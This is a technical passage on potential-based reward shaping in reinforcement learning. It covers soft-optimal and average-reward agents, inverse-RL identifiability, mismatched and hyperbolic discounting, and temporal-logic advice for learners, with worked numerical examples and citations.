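| Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 | 9, −9 | 9 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The last potential is the ordinary V*. It makes both rewards on the walk zero, so their standard deviation is zero and they can't be divided by it. A close approximation of V* would leave a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by that would make the agent almost deterministic.

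The remedy is to compute the standard deviation from the original rewards and use it whether or not the agent receives shaping. Shaped and unshaped agents then have the same effective β. Some rules also subtract the mean reward at every step. This changes the policy if the agent can influence when the episode ends, for the same reason a constant entropy bonus per step did.

### Potentials over actions

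A designer may have advice about actions as well as states, such as that turning left at a junction is usually right. The designer can encode this advice as a potential Φ(s, a), with shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a' is the agent's next action. For a fixed policy π, shaping changes the action values to Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the shift differs between actions in the same state.

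*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) corrects for shaping in an ordinary agent by having it choose the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a). A soft agent needs to add the potential back before the softmax, both when it acts and when it calculates the next state's value in its learning target. The sum Q' + Φ then satisfies the unshaped soft Bellman equation, so the agent learns the original policy.

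Forgetting the correction is more serious for a soft agent than for a greedy one. In the example with Q-values of 2 and 1, an action potential of (0.5, 0) reduces them to 1.5 and 1. A greedy agent still picks the first action, but the soft agent's probability of choosing it falls from 73% to 62%. Any potential that differs across the actions in a state changes the soft agent's policy, even if it is too small to change the order of the actions and so leaves the greedy policy unchanged.

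Another approach is to remove the shaping reward gradually. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping does this to guarantee policy invariance by the end of training, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). Behboudian and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 after showing that an earlier way of converting arbitrary advice into an action-dependent potential could change the optimal policy.

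### Changing the prior

In a single decision, leaving an action potential uncorrected has the same effect as changing the prior. The softmax multiplies π0(a | s) by exp(β(Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a))), and the factor exp(−βΦ(s, a)) can be absorbed into the prior. In the example, subtracting (1, 0) from the Q-values gives the same policy as keeping them and changing the prior from (50%, 50%) to (27%, 73%).

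The correction that Adamczyk and colleagues used to replace π* with π0 works for any two priors. When the prior changes from π0 to π1, the designer adds

(1/β) log(π0(a | s) / π1(a | s))

to the reward. The soft-optimal policy and V* then stay the same, while Q* changes by the added term. With Q-values of 2 and 1 and β = 1, changing from a uniform prior to (80%, 20%) would raise the first action's probability from 73% to 92%. The correction subtracts 0.47 from its reward and adds 0.92 to the other action's reward, which restores the 73%.

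For every policy, the penalty for departing from π1 differs from the penalty for departing from π0 by exactly this correction, so the correction preserves the ranking of all policies. It is generally not potential-based, but this does not contradict the converse, which assumes a fixed prior. A designer who replaces the reference model partway through language-model tuning would apply the same formula to the probability of each whole response.

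A change in transition probabilities needs a different correction. For a reward r(s, a), Adamczyk and colleagues add γ times the expected V*(s') under the old probabilities and subtract γ times its expectation under the new ones. This requires the designer to know V*, whereas the correction for a changed prior requires only the two priors and β.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An observer who watches a soft-optimal agent for long enough can learn its policy exactly, but still cannot tell which potential to remove from the reward. If β is unknown, the observer also cannot determine the reward's scale, because an agent with rewards R and β = 2 behaves the same as one with rewards 2R and β = 1.

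To settle on one reward, the observer has to impose a further condition, called a normalization. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes a general one, in which the observer chooses a distribution μ over actions and a number g(s) for each state, and requires

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s)

If we substitute the formula for all rewards compatible with the policy into this condition, we get a Bellman equation for the unknown potential. The equation evaluates the fixed policy μ, so it has only one bounded solution, and the reward is therefore unique. The observer can estimate the agent's policy with a classifier, solve the Bellman equation by regression, and calculate the reward.

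If μ puts all its weight on one action, often a "do nothing" option worth zero, the condition fixes that action's reward. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state must average zero. On the path with β = 5, different conditions give the following rewards.

| State and action | Waiting and going back earn 0 | Rewards average 0 in each state | V* is 0 in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
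| A, forward | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| A, wait | 0 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| B, forward | 1 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| B, back | 0 | −0.21 | −0.22 |

The rewards in all three columns produce the same soft-optimal policy, so observing the agent in this environment cannot distinguish them, no matter how much data is collected. The first column recovers the true reward because its condition happens to be true. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* notes that many maximum-entropy methods in effect make a choice like the third, which treats the agent as if it cared only about immediate reward.

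The choice of reward matters when the observer uses it to predict behaviour in new conditions. If the agent's discount factor dropped to 0, the observer would predict a 99% chance that the agent goes forward at B using the first reward, 89% using the second and 83% using the third.

A good normalization therefore needs evidence beyond the observed choices. Medical records, for instance, might include treatment outcomes as well as the treatments chosen. If those outcomes measure the reward, their average in each state gives g, with μ equal to the doctors' policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a least-squares criterion to select one member of the class. This makes the estimate unique, but the true reward need not satisfy the criterion.

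Observing a second environment can also help identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* considers two agents with the same reward r(s, a) but different discount factors or transition probabilities. A change to the reward leaves both policies unchanged only if, in each environment, it equals the expected shaping reward from some potential. Adding a constant always meets this condition, because a constant potential produces it in either environment. If no other change does, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. When actions don't affect the next state, the second environment doesn't narrow down the reward any further, because shaping can add any function of the state to the reward in either environment.

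Even in one environment, a soft-optimal policy can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward's form is restricted. Gleave and Toyer study rewards that depend only on the current state, in deterministic environments. Adding a shaping reward preserves this form only if all the states reachable in one step from any given state have the same potential. If every two states are linked by a chain in which neighbouring states can be reached in one step from a common state, the potential must be constant, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

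This condition fails on a grid coloured like a chessboard if every move goes to a neighbouring square. The agent alternates between white and black whatever it does, so adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one leaves its policy unchanged. Allowing the agent to stay on its square removes this ambiguity about the reward.

The recovery from two environments relies on a reward that does not depend on the next state. When the reward does depend on it, Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred reward can imply any value for the expected reward of an action whose transition probabilities change. In the earlier example, adding 1 for reaching X and subtracting 1 for reaching Y had no effect because the two outcomes were equally likely. If the probability of X rises to 90%, the same change adds 0.8 to the action's expected reward, but behaviour observed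 under the original probabilities would not show whether the reward had been changed.

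## Average reward: what shaping preserves and how the wrong discount breaks it

Discounting makes early rewards count for more than late ones, but in a task with no set end, such as keeping a robot walking, a designer may care only about the average reward per step. The difference can matter in practice. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) report that a widely used discounted algorithm controlled a simulated swimmer poorly with the usual discount factor of 0.99 and solved the task only after they carefully tuned that factor.

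With no discount in the objective, the matching shaping reward has γ = 1:

F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s)

With γ set to 1 in the shaping term, a bounded potential leaves every policy's average reward unchanged, though it can still change the ranking of policies whose averages are equal. With any other γ, shaping can also change how policies rank by average reward.

### Gain, bias and the Bellman equation

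Write R_t for the reward at step t. The gain of a policy π from state s is its long-run average reward per step:

g^π(s) = lim (1/T) E[R_0 + R_1 + … + R_(T−1)] as T → ∞

In a finite MDP, this limit exists for every policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The gain can depend on the starting state if the agent may get stuck in different parts of the environment. If the agent always ends up in the same set of states, the gain doesn't depend on where it starts.

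The gain ignores anything that happens only a few times. The bias counts it, by adding up the rewards above the gain:

h^π(s) = E[(R_0 − g^π(s)) + (R_1 − g^π(s)) + …]

A policy that earns 2 on the first step and 1 on every later step has a gain of 1, a bias of 1 and a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) + 1. In general, a policy π with gain g^π and bias h^π has discounted value g^π(s)/(1 − γ) + h^π(s) in state s, plus an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) uses this limit to define the optimal bias. It calls a policy bias-optimal if the gap between its discounted value and the optimal one goes to zero in every state as γ approaches 1. Every bias-optimal policy has the highest gain, but the converse is false.

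When the gain is a single number, gain and bias satisfy the Poisson equation, the average-reward counterpart of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

g^π + h^π(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + h^π(s')]

where π chooses a. For optimal play, a maximum over actions replaces the policy:

g* + h(s) = max_a E[R(s, a, s') + h(s')]

Since h appears on both sides of the Poisson equation with no discount, adding a constant to h gives another solution. The bias is the solution whose long-run average under the policy is zero.

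### Bounded potentials preserve every gain

The undiscounted shaping rewards along the first T steps of a trajectory add up to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If Φ always lies between −M and M, this sum is at most 2M in size, so dividing it by T makes it vanish as T grows. Shaping therefore leaves every policy's gain unchanged from every starting state, which preserves the ranking of policies. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) uses the same cancellation to analyze how shaping affects learning speed. The argument applies to each trajectory separately, so it also covers policies that have memory or cycle through states forever. It applies only to the average reward, and an objective that also penalizes the variance of the rewards needs a separate analysis.

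Unlike under discounting, the total shaping reward may never converge, because Φ(s_T) keeps changing as the agent moves. The average still converges.

The Bellman proof also carries over, but it proves less than before. The same rearrangement of the optimality equation gives

g* + (h(s) − Φ(s)) = max_a E[R(s, a, s') + Φ(s') − Φ(s) + (h(s') − Φ(s'))]

So g* and h − Φ solve the shaped equation, and the same actions attain the maximum. In a finite MDP, all bounded solutions of this equation have the same g, so shaping doesn't change the optimal gain. Unlike the discounted equation, whose only bounded solution is the shaped value function, this equation has many solutions, and h − Φ need not be the one that equals the bias.

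Under average reward, adding a constant c to the reward at every step also preserves the ranking of policies, because it raises every policy's gain by c. No bounded potential can produce this change. Under discounting, the same constant is a shaping reward with potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but the magnitude of that potential grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

A continuing task may include failures that force the agent to start again, as when a robot falls over. Adamczyk and colleagues follow earlier work in treating the new starting state as the next state after the failure, and they penalize the agent for the reset. The shaping reward has to follow the same convention, so the last step before a restart should earn Φ(start) − Φ(s). Under the usual rule for episodic tasks, which sets the final potential to zero, the shaping rewards would add up to −Φ(start) in every episode, and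 the agent could collect this amount more often by ending its episodes sooner.

Suppose Φ(start) = −10 and there is no reset penalty. Reaching the goal takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 1, while falling into a pit takes 2 steps and gives no reward. The true gains are 0.05 and 0. With a final potential of zero, shaping adds 10 to every episode, so the gains become 11/20 = 0.55 for the goal and 10/2 = 5 for the pit. Using Φ(start) as the final potential restores the true gains.

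Shaping can change the gain through the reset penalty. Adamczyk and colleagues set this penalty from a rolling average of the agent's other rewards. If the agent trains on shaped rewards, the potential can change that average and therefore the penalty. A designer can avoid this by calculating the penalty from the original rewards.

### Unbounded potentials

If staying put in the endless counter from before gives a reward of 0.5 per step and moving up gives 0, the best gain is 0.5. With Φ(n) = n, always moving up gets a shaping reward of 1 on every step, so its gain rises from 0 to 1 and it becomes the best policy. This happens because the boundary term Φ(s_T) grows as fast as T, so dividing by T does not remove it.

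The same potential does not change the agent's preferences under discounting, because γ^T × T goes to zero as T grows. Changing them on this counter took a potential of γ^(−n).

A bound on Φ is sufficient but not necessary. The proof requires that E[Φ(s_T)]/T go to zero under every policy. The unbounded potential √n meets this condition on the counter. Whether a potential meets it also depends on how fast the agent can move. If one action doubled n, even log n would fail, because it would rise by log 2, or about 0.69, each time the agent took it.

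For example, if the potential for a walking robot is its distance from its starting point, F is the change in that distance at each step, so shaping adds the robot's average outward speed to its gain. The designer may want the robot to move fast, but this potential adds speed to the objective instead of only helping the robot learn the original one.

Potentials that change during training must be bounded over time as well as over states, a condition that Bahrpeyma states for discounted continuing tasks. A learned potential may violate this condition because the Bellman equation fixes average-reward values only up to a constant, so a learner's estimates of them can drift. If a potential built from such estimates rises by 0.01 in every state at every step, every policy's gain appears 0.01 too high. This uniform drift does not change how the policies rank, but a drift that differs between states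 can.

### Shaping can change the bias

Shaping leaves the gain alone, so it changes the first T terms of the bias by E[Φ(s_T)] − Φ(s). If the probabilities of being in each state settle down over time, E[Φ(s_T)] approaches the policy's long-run average potential, which we can write as Φ̄^π(s). Then

h'^π(s) = h^π(s) − Φ(s) + Φ̄^π(s)

The probabilities converge in any finite aperiodic chain, meaning one that does not cycle through groups of states with a fixed period. In a periodic chain they keep oscillating, but their running average still converges (Dai, 2022, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*). The formula holds for periodic chains too if the bias of a periodic policy is defined as the limit of the running average of its partial sums.

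Under discounting, the shift was −Φ(s) for every policy. The extra term Φ̄^π(s) depends on how often the policy visits each state, so shaping can change the ranking of policies with equal gains.

Suppose the agent starts in S and must enter either A or B, neither of which it can leave. Entering A gives a reward of 1, entering B gives 0, and every later step in either state gives 0. Both choices have a gain of 0, but entering A has a bias of 1 and entering B has a bias of 0. Now let Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(S) = Φ(A) = 0. Entering B gives a shaping reward of 5, and each later step there gives 5 − 5 = 0. The bias of entering B becomes 5, so an agent that breaks ties by bias switches from A to B.

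A discounted agent would have to pay the 5 back, through a charge of (1 − γ)Φ(B) for every step it stays in B.

| Factor in F and in the objective | Shaping reward on entering B | Shaping reward per later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 5 |

As γ rises, the penalties get smaller and take longer to cancel the bonus. They have cancelled half of the bonus of 5 after about 7 steps with γ = 0.9 and about 69 steps with γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the penalties are zero and the agent keeps the whole bonus.

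The course notes *Reward Shaping* subtract Φ(s_T) at the last step of undiscounted, fixed-length tasks to cancel the accumulated potential. An average-reward task has no last step at which to do this.

The same problem appears in the Bellman equation. At A and B it reduces to h(A) = h(A) and h(B) = h(B), which any numbers satisfy. Subtracting the potential from the original values gives h(A) = 0 and h(B) = −5. A learner with these estimates in the shaped task values entering B at 5 − 5 = 0 and still chooses A. But the bias must average zero in the long run, so h(B) must be 0, which makes entering B worth 5. A learner that starts with estimates of zero would therefore choose B.

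Shaping can reverse which of two loops has the higher bias even if the agent is never stuck. Suppose it starts in S and can repeat either loop forever. The loop through X gives a reward of 1 on the way out and −1 on the way back, while the loop through Y gives no reward. Both have a gain of 0. The running totals on the X loop alternate between 1 and 0, so its bias is 0.5, compared with 0 for the Y loop. If Φ(Y) = 2 and the other potentials are zero, the rewards on the Y loop become 2 and −2. Its running totals then alternate between 2 and 0, so its bias rises to 1, while the X loop's stays at 0.5.

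Shaping preserves the bias ranking if all policies with the highest gain have the same long-run average potential. This happens, for instance, when they take different routes to the same loop and then stay on it. When these averages differ, a designer who cares about one-off rewards can instead use a discount factor γ close to 1, with the same γ in F. For each γ, shaping then subtracts Φ(s) from every policy's discounted value at state s, so the bias-optimal policies stay the same in the limit as γ approaches 1.

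Even when the gains differ, a shaping bonus can outweigh the difference for many steps. If A gave a reward of 0.01 per step after entry and B still gave none, A would have the higher gain. But B would start the shaped task with a lead of 4, which A would need 400 steps to make up. In an experiment that compared total shaped reward over 200 steps, B would therefore score higher.

### Leaving the old discount in F

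Researchers usually judge discounted agents by their total or average reward, as Adamczyk and colleagues point out. A designer might therefore switch to an average-reward algorithm and keep the existing shaping code, with γ still below 1. To find the effect, split the shaping reward in two:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The bracket contributes nothing to the gain if Φ is bounded. The remaining term recurs on every step, so

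g'^π(s) = g^π(s) − (1 − γ)Φ̄^π(s)

Suppose the agent chooses once between A and B and then stays there. Staying in A gives a reward of 1.00 per step, and staying in B gives 1.05. With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shaped reward for staying in B is 1.05 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.95, so the agent now prefers A, where the reward is still 1.00. With γ = 1, the shaped reward for staying in B would be 1.05, the same as without shaping.

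The leftover term rewards low-potential states, the opposite of what the designer intended. For example, if Φ is minus the distance to a goal, the agent receives (1 − γ) times its distance from the goal on every step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays 50 steps from the goal earns 0.5 per step.

Adding a constant to Φ shifts every gain equally, so only differences in potential matter here. The error can reorder two policies only if their gains differ by no more than (1 − γ)(max Φ − min Φ). The same expression bounds the average reward the agent can lose. In the example, the bound is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.05.

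This bound is less reassuring when the potential approximates the discounted optimal value V*, as designers often intend, because V* includes a term g/(1 − γ) and can be very large. If Φ = V*, the shaped reward, averaged over next states, is the discounted advantage Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is never positive, and it is zero for actions that are optimal under the discounted objective. A policy that always takes such actions therefore has a shaped gain of 0, the highest possible. The average-reward agent then judges policies by the discounted objective that the designer meant to abandon.

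In the example, V* with γ = 0.9 is 10 for A and 10.5 for B. With shaping, staying in A earns 1.00 + 9 − 10 = 0, and staying in B earns 1.05 + 9.45 − 10.5 = 0. Shaping has removed B's advantage of 0.05 per step, so an agent that maximizes the shaped gain has no reason to choose B.

### Two different discount factors

The extra rewards from a mismatch also build up when the agent does discount. If F uses γ and the agent discounts by δ < 1, the score becomes

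J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s_0)] + (γ − δ) E[Φ(s_1) + δΦ(s_2) + δ²Φ(s_3) + …]

Multiplying the equation by 1 − δ and letting δ approach 1 gives back the formula for the gain.

Suppose the agent enters A or B from a starting state with potential zero, receives no reward for entering, and has δ = 0.99. Without shaping, A is worth 99 and B is worth 103.95. With Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.9 in F, the last term is −0.09 × 100 = −9, so B falls to 94.95 and the agent chooses A. Even with the closer values γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.995, the error can shift the comparison between two policies by as much as the full range of the potential.

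A single visit to a state can change which choice is optimal if the state's potential is large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an agent that chooses between two next states, where one has potential X and all other potentials are zero. If the agent spends one step in the state with potential X and then leaves, shaping adds γX on arrival and subtracts δX on departure. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.99 and X = 12, the total is −1.08, which would overturn an advantage of 1.

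The same work derives a consequence for an observer who infers a reward from behaviour. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they order all policies alike, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains. The observer's uncertainty about the potential is harmless while the discount factor stays the same. But if someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount factor, the rewards that fit the behaviour can be at distance 1 from each other in any environment where the agent's action affects the next state in at least one state.

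### Hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Hyperbolic discounting often fits human behaviour better in studies. It gives a reward t steps away the weight d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) for some k > 0. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Take a shaping reward cΦ(s') − Φ(s) with a constant c, in an episode that ends in a state with potential zero. Its weighted total is

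−Φ(s_0) + [c × d(0) − d(1)]Φ(s_1) + [c × d(1) − d(2)]Φ(s_2) + …

The brackets all vanish only if each weight is c times the previous one, which is exponential discounting. Hyperbolic weights fall by a half, then a third, then a quarter, so no single c works.

If an agent makes its whole plan at the start, the designer can make the potentials cancel again by setting the factor at step t to d(t + 1)/d(t), which is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. This does not work for an agent that replans at each step, because it restarts its discounting from the present each time.

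*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates such a change of mind with a gym example. The agent can go home, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, or buy a membership, which gives −1. After buying it, the agent can go home or exercise, which gives −16 immediately and 30 one step later. With k = 1, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

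"Optimal" then has several reasonable meanings. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent makes a new plan in each state and expects to follow it, so it buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying the membership. All three behave the same way whenever discounting is exponential.

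If the state after exercising has a potential of 24 and every other state has a potential of 0, the shaping reward adds 24c to exercising and subtracts 24 from the benefit that follows. Going home is still worth 0 in both places.

| Factor c in F | Full plan, valued at the start | Exercising, valued at the gym |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1 | −1 |
| 1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3 |

With c = 1/2, the resolute and naive agents no longer buy the membership. With c = 2/3, the naive and sophisticated agents buy it and exercise. Each factor preserves the value of exercising as judged at one point in time but changes it as judged at the other.

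Skalse and Abate work with episodes of limited length, partly because hyperbolic discount weights sum to infinity. They define shaping as any reward change that lowers every Q-value in each state s by Φ(s), where the Q-values are those of a naive or a sophisticated agent. They prove that such a change exists for every reward and every potential, and that it can be computed by working backwards from the end of the episode. The change has no simple formula and depends on the transition probabilities and the type of agent.

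In the gym example, working backwards for the sophisticated agent changes the reward for exercising to −4 and the later benefit to 6, which matches the shaping reward with c = 1/2. For the naive agent, the reward for buying the membership must also rise from −1 to 1, because at the start this agent now values exercising and the benefit at −4/2 + 6/3 = 0 in total, compared with 2 in the original task. Ordinary shaping would not change this reward, because buying the membership begins and ends in states with potential zero.

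Skalse and Abate also prove that if agents apply a softmax to these Q-values, a naive agent's behaviour determines its reward up to naive shaping. The same holds for sophisticated agents and sophisticated shaping. They leave the resolute case open because a resolute agent's choice in a state can depend on the time.

The remaining ambiguity matters if the observer wants to use the reward with a different discount function. If two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then in almost any episodic environment, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the first function but different behaviour under the second. An observer of a hyperbolic agent therefore generally cannot infer what would be optimal under exponential discounting, even with unlimited data. If the two functions give the next step the same weight but differ later, the result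 guarantees only that some environment has this problem.

### Entropy-regularized average reward

In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each step and maximize the long-run average of the result. Both proofs for discounted soft-optimal policies also work here. A bounded potential adds nothing to the average, so shaping leaves every policy's regularized gain unchanged. The soft Bellman equation now has a unique solution only up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect the softmax, so the soft-optimal policy stays the same.

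Regularization also removes most of the ties that made the bias unsafe. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), which studies large populations of interacting agents, uses the fact that each set of Q-values has exactly one best distribution over actions. Adamczyk and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, and they derive a formula for the difference between two policies' regularized gains. Applied to the soft-optimal policy π*, it implies that any other policy π falls short by

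(1/β) × the average of KL(π ‖ π*) over the states that π visits

This is zero only if π matches π* in every state, so there is no second optimal policy for shaping to favour. The assumption is necessary, because in the earlier example, where the agent gets stuck in A or B, its one choice in S has no effect on the regularized gain and the tie remains.

A mismatched discount is more harmful here because it can change the soft-optimal policy even when the mismatch is too small to reorder any actions. Suppose an agent can move freely between A and B, and each step gives a reward of 1.00 if it ends in A and 1.05 if it ends in B. With a uniform prior and β = 10, the agent chooses B 62% of the time. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 1 leaves this probability at 62%. With γ = 0.99 in F it falls to 60%, and with γ = 0.9 it falls to 38%.

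## Shaping average-reward learners

A bounded state potential with γ = 1 leaves every policy's average reward unchanged, but it can affect how quickly an agent learns. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses potentials to advise an average-reward learner about its actions. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Falcon Dai and Matthew Walter) calculates how far shaping can change a bound on the reward an agent loses while learning.

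Jiang and colleagues present their work as the first shaping framework for average-reward learning. Dai and Walter had already proved in 2019 that a state potential preserves every gain, but they did not test a shaped learner. Jiang and colleagues use a different potential, which does not preserve every gain.

### Learning values and the gain together

An average-reward learner has to estimate the gain as well as the values of actions. A classical method is R-learning, which Anton Schwartz introduced in 1993. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', the agent computes the error

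δ = r − ḡ + max_b Q(s', b) − Q(s, a)

where ḡ is its current estimate of the gain. It then moves Q(s, a) by a fraction of δ. It also adjusts ḡ, but only after steps on which it took the action it rated highest.

Schwartz gave no proof that R-learning converges. Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced differential Q-learning in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020). It uses the temporal-difference error δ to adjust the average-reward estimate ḡ after every step. They proved that it converges, assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the correct action values are unique up to a constant. Jiang and colleagues use differential Q-learning throughout, and in one of their tasks it replaces the R-learning update of an earlier algorithm.

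### Two potentials over actions

Jiang and colleagues use a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action. Write a*(s) for the optimal action in s under the original rewards. Their shaping reward is

F(s, a, s') = Φ(s', a*(s')) − Φ(s, a)

The first term uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Over T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

Φ(s_T, a*(s_T)) − Φ(s_0, a_0) + Σ [Φ(s_t, a*(s_t)) − Φ(s_t, a_t)]

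where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. If the agent always takes the optimal action, every bracket is zero and the potentials telescope. For any other policy the brackets can keep accumulating, which changes its gain by the long-run average of Φ(s, a*(s)) − Φ(s, a). When the advice is good, optimal actions have the highest potentials, so this change is a bonus for ignoring the advice.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, so the designer correctly recommends the left by giving it a potential of 2 and the right a potential of 0. Pressing left earns a shaping reward of 2 − 2 = 0, but pressing right earns 2 − 0 = 2. With shaping, the right button therefore yields a total reward of 2 per step, compared with 1 for the left.

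Look-ahead advice, from *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003), is an alternative that uses the next action a' the agent actually takes. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is Φ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). These rewards telescope to Φ(s_T, a_T) − Φ(s_0, a_0) for every policy, so a bounded potential leaves every policy's gain unchanged.

| Policy | Original gain | Shaped gain, best next action | Shaped gain, actual next action |
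|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternate | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When F uses the best next action, the original optimal policy remains optimal if a*(s) also maximizes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a) in every state. Here the left button's Q* is 1 higher than the right button's, but its potential is 2 higher, so the condition fails. If the potentials were 0.5 for left and 0 for right, pressing right would earn only 0.5 and pressing left would still be best.

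### Recovering the original policy

Jiang and colleagues do not try to find the best policy for the shaped rewards. Their agent learns shifted values, Q̂ = Q* − Φ, and takes the action with the highest Q̂ + Φ. The shifted values satisfy

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + Q̂(s', b)] − g*

where b is the action with the highest Q̂(s', b) + Φ(s', b). An ordinary Bellman equation would instead use the action with the highest Q̂, which can lead to the wrong policy.

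If we set Q* to 0 for the left button, it is −1 for the right button. Subtracting the potentials gives Q̂ values of −2 and −1, so an agent that compared them directly would press right. Adding the potentials back restores 0 and −1, and the agent presses left.

Look-ahead advice needs the same correction, even though it preserves every gain. Suppose the agent always presses left and considers pressing right once before returning to left. The single press earns 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, compared with 1 for staying with left, so it looks better. The comparison leaves out the matching loss of 2, which falls on the previous step, when the agent moves from left to right. An agent that repeatedly improved its policy this way would switch to always pressing right and keep that policy.

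Computing F for Jiang and colleagues' method requires a*(s'), which the agent does not yet know. They therefore use the action b that the agent currently considers best. The learning error becomes

δ = r − ḡ + [Q̂(s', b) + Φ(s', b)] − [Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a)]

This equals the error of an unshaped learner whose estimates are Q̂ + Φ. If the agent stores its values in a table, shaping therefore has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates, just as Wiewiora proved for state potentials under discounting. A neural-network learner differs because Φ remains a fixed part of the value estimate while the network learns the rest.

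Adding a constant to Φ also has no effect, since the constant cancels in the error. Müller and Kudenko use such a shift to make shaping more effective for discounted learners, where it changes F by (γ − 1) times the constant, but this change is zero at γ = 1.

### The shifted values are not unique

As with other average-reward values, adding the same constant to every value of Q̂ gives another solution of its equation, and it does not change which action is b. Jiang and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that the solution is unique when there are finitely many states and actions. They argue that the equations form a "fully-determined linear system", but although there are as many equations as unknown values, at least one equation is redundant.

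For the buttons, the equations require only that Q̂ be 1 higher for right than for left. Values of −2 for left and −1 for right satisfy this, but so do 0 and 1. The learner's initial estimates determine which solution it finds. In differential Q-learning, each update changes ḡ by η times the change in the Q-value. If all estimates start at zero and η = 1, the two Q̂ values must therefore add up to the final gain of 1, so the learner converges to 0 and 1. Adding Φ gives 2 and 1, and the agent still presses left. Wan and colleagues note that offsets in general do not affect the policy, because it depends only on relative values.

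In some environments, solutions to the average-reward optimality equation can differ by more than an additive constant. Suppose staying in state A or state B gives a reward of 1, and moving between them gives 0. The best gain is 1, and any values for A and B that differ by at most 1 satisfy the equation. An agent that follows such values moves at most once, so its gain is still 1.

*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that earlier convergence studies focused on cases where the solution is unique up to a constant, so that all solutions lie on a straight line. It considers the wider class of weakly communicating MDPs, which can also include states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) cites a proof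 that the set of solutions for this class may not even be convex.

The recovery method therefore works despite the mistaken claim, but it does not provide policy invariance in the usual sense, because an unmodified average-reward algorithm could learn a different policy from the same shaped rewards.

### From a logical formula to a potential

Jiang and colleagues build Φ from advice written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In one example, a cleaning robot gets the advice "always keep the human visible", because trash tends to appear near people. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that follows the robot's path and records whether it has broken the rule.

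The program then combines the automaton's states with those of the environment and searches for the winning region, the state-action pairs from which the robot can guarantee that it won't break the rule. This can exclude an action that looks safe now. If the human might step into a side room on the next move, the robot may have to move closer while it can still see them. The calculation requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

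Every pair in the winning region receives the same potential C, and every other pair receives a lower one. For the cleaning robot, C is 1, and the potential outside the region is the negative of the distance to the region. When the robot cannot see the human, the winning region is unknown and the potential is −6.

The construction covers safety formulas, which state that something bad never happens. For some of these, whether an action is safe depends on what happened earlier, so a potential over states and actions is not enough. Rules that require a condition to hold in every state, such as "always keep the human visible", do not have this problem.

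### Tests with correct and imperfect advice

Jiang and colleagues compared shaping against differential Q-learning alone and against shielding, which blocks actions that violate the advice. They tested each method with correct advice and with advice that the best policy must violate.

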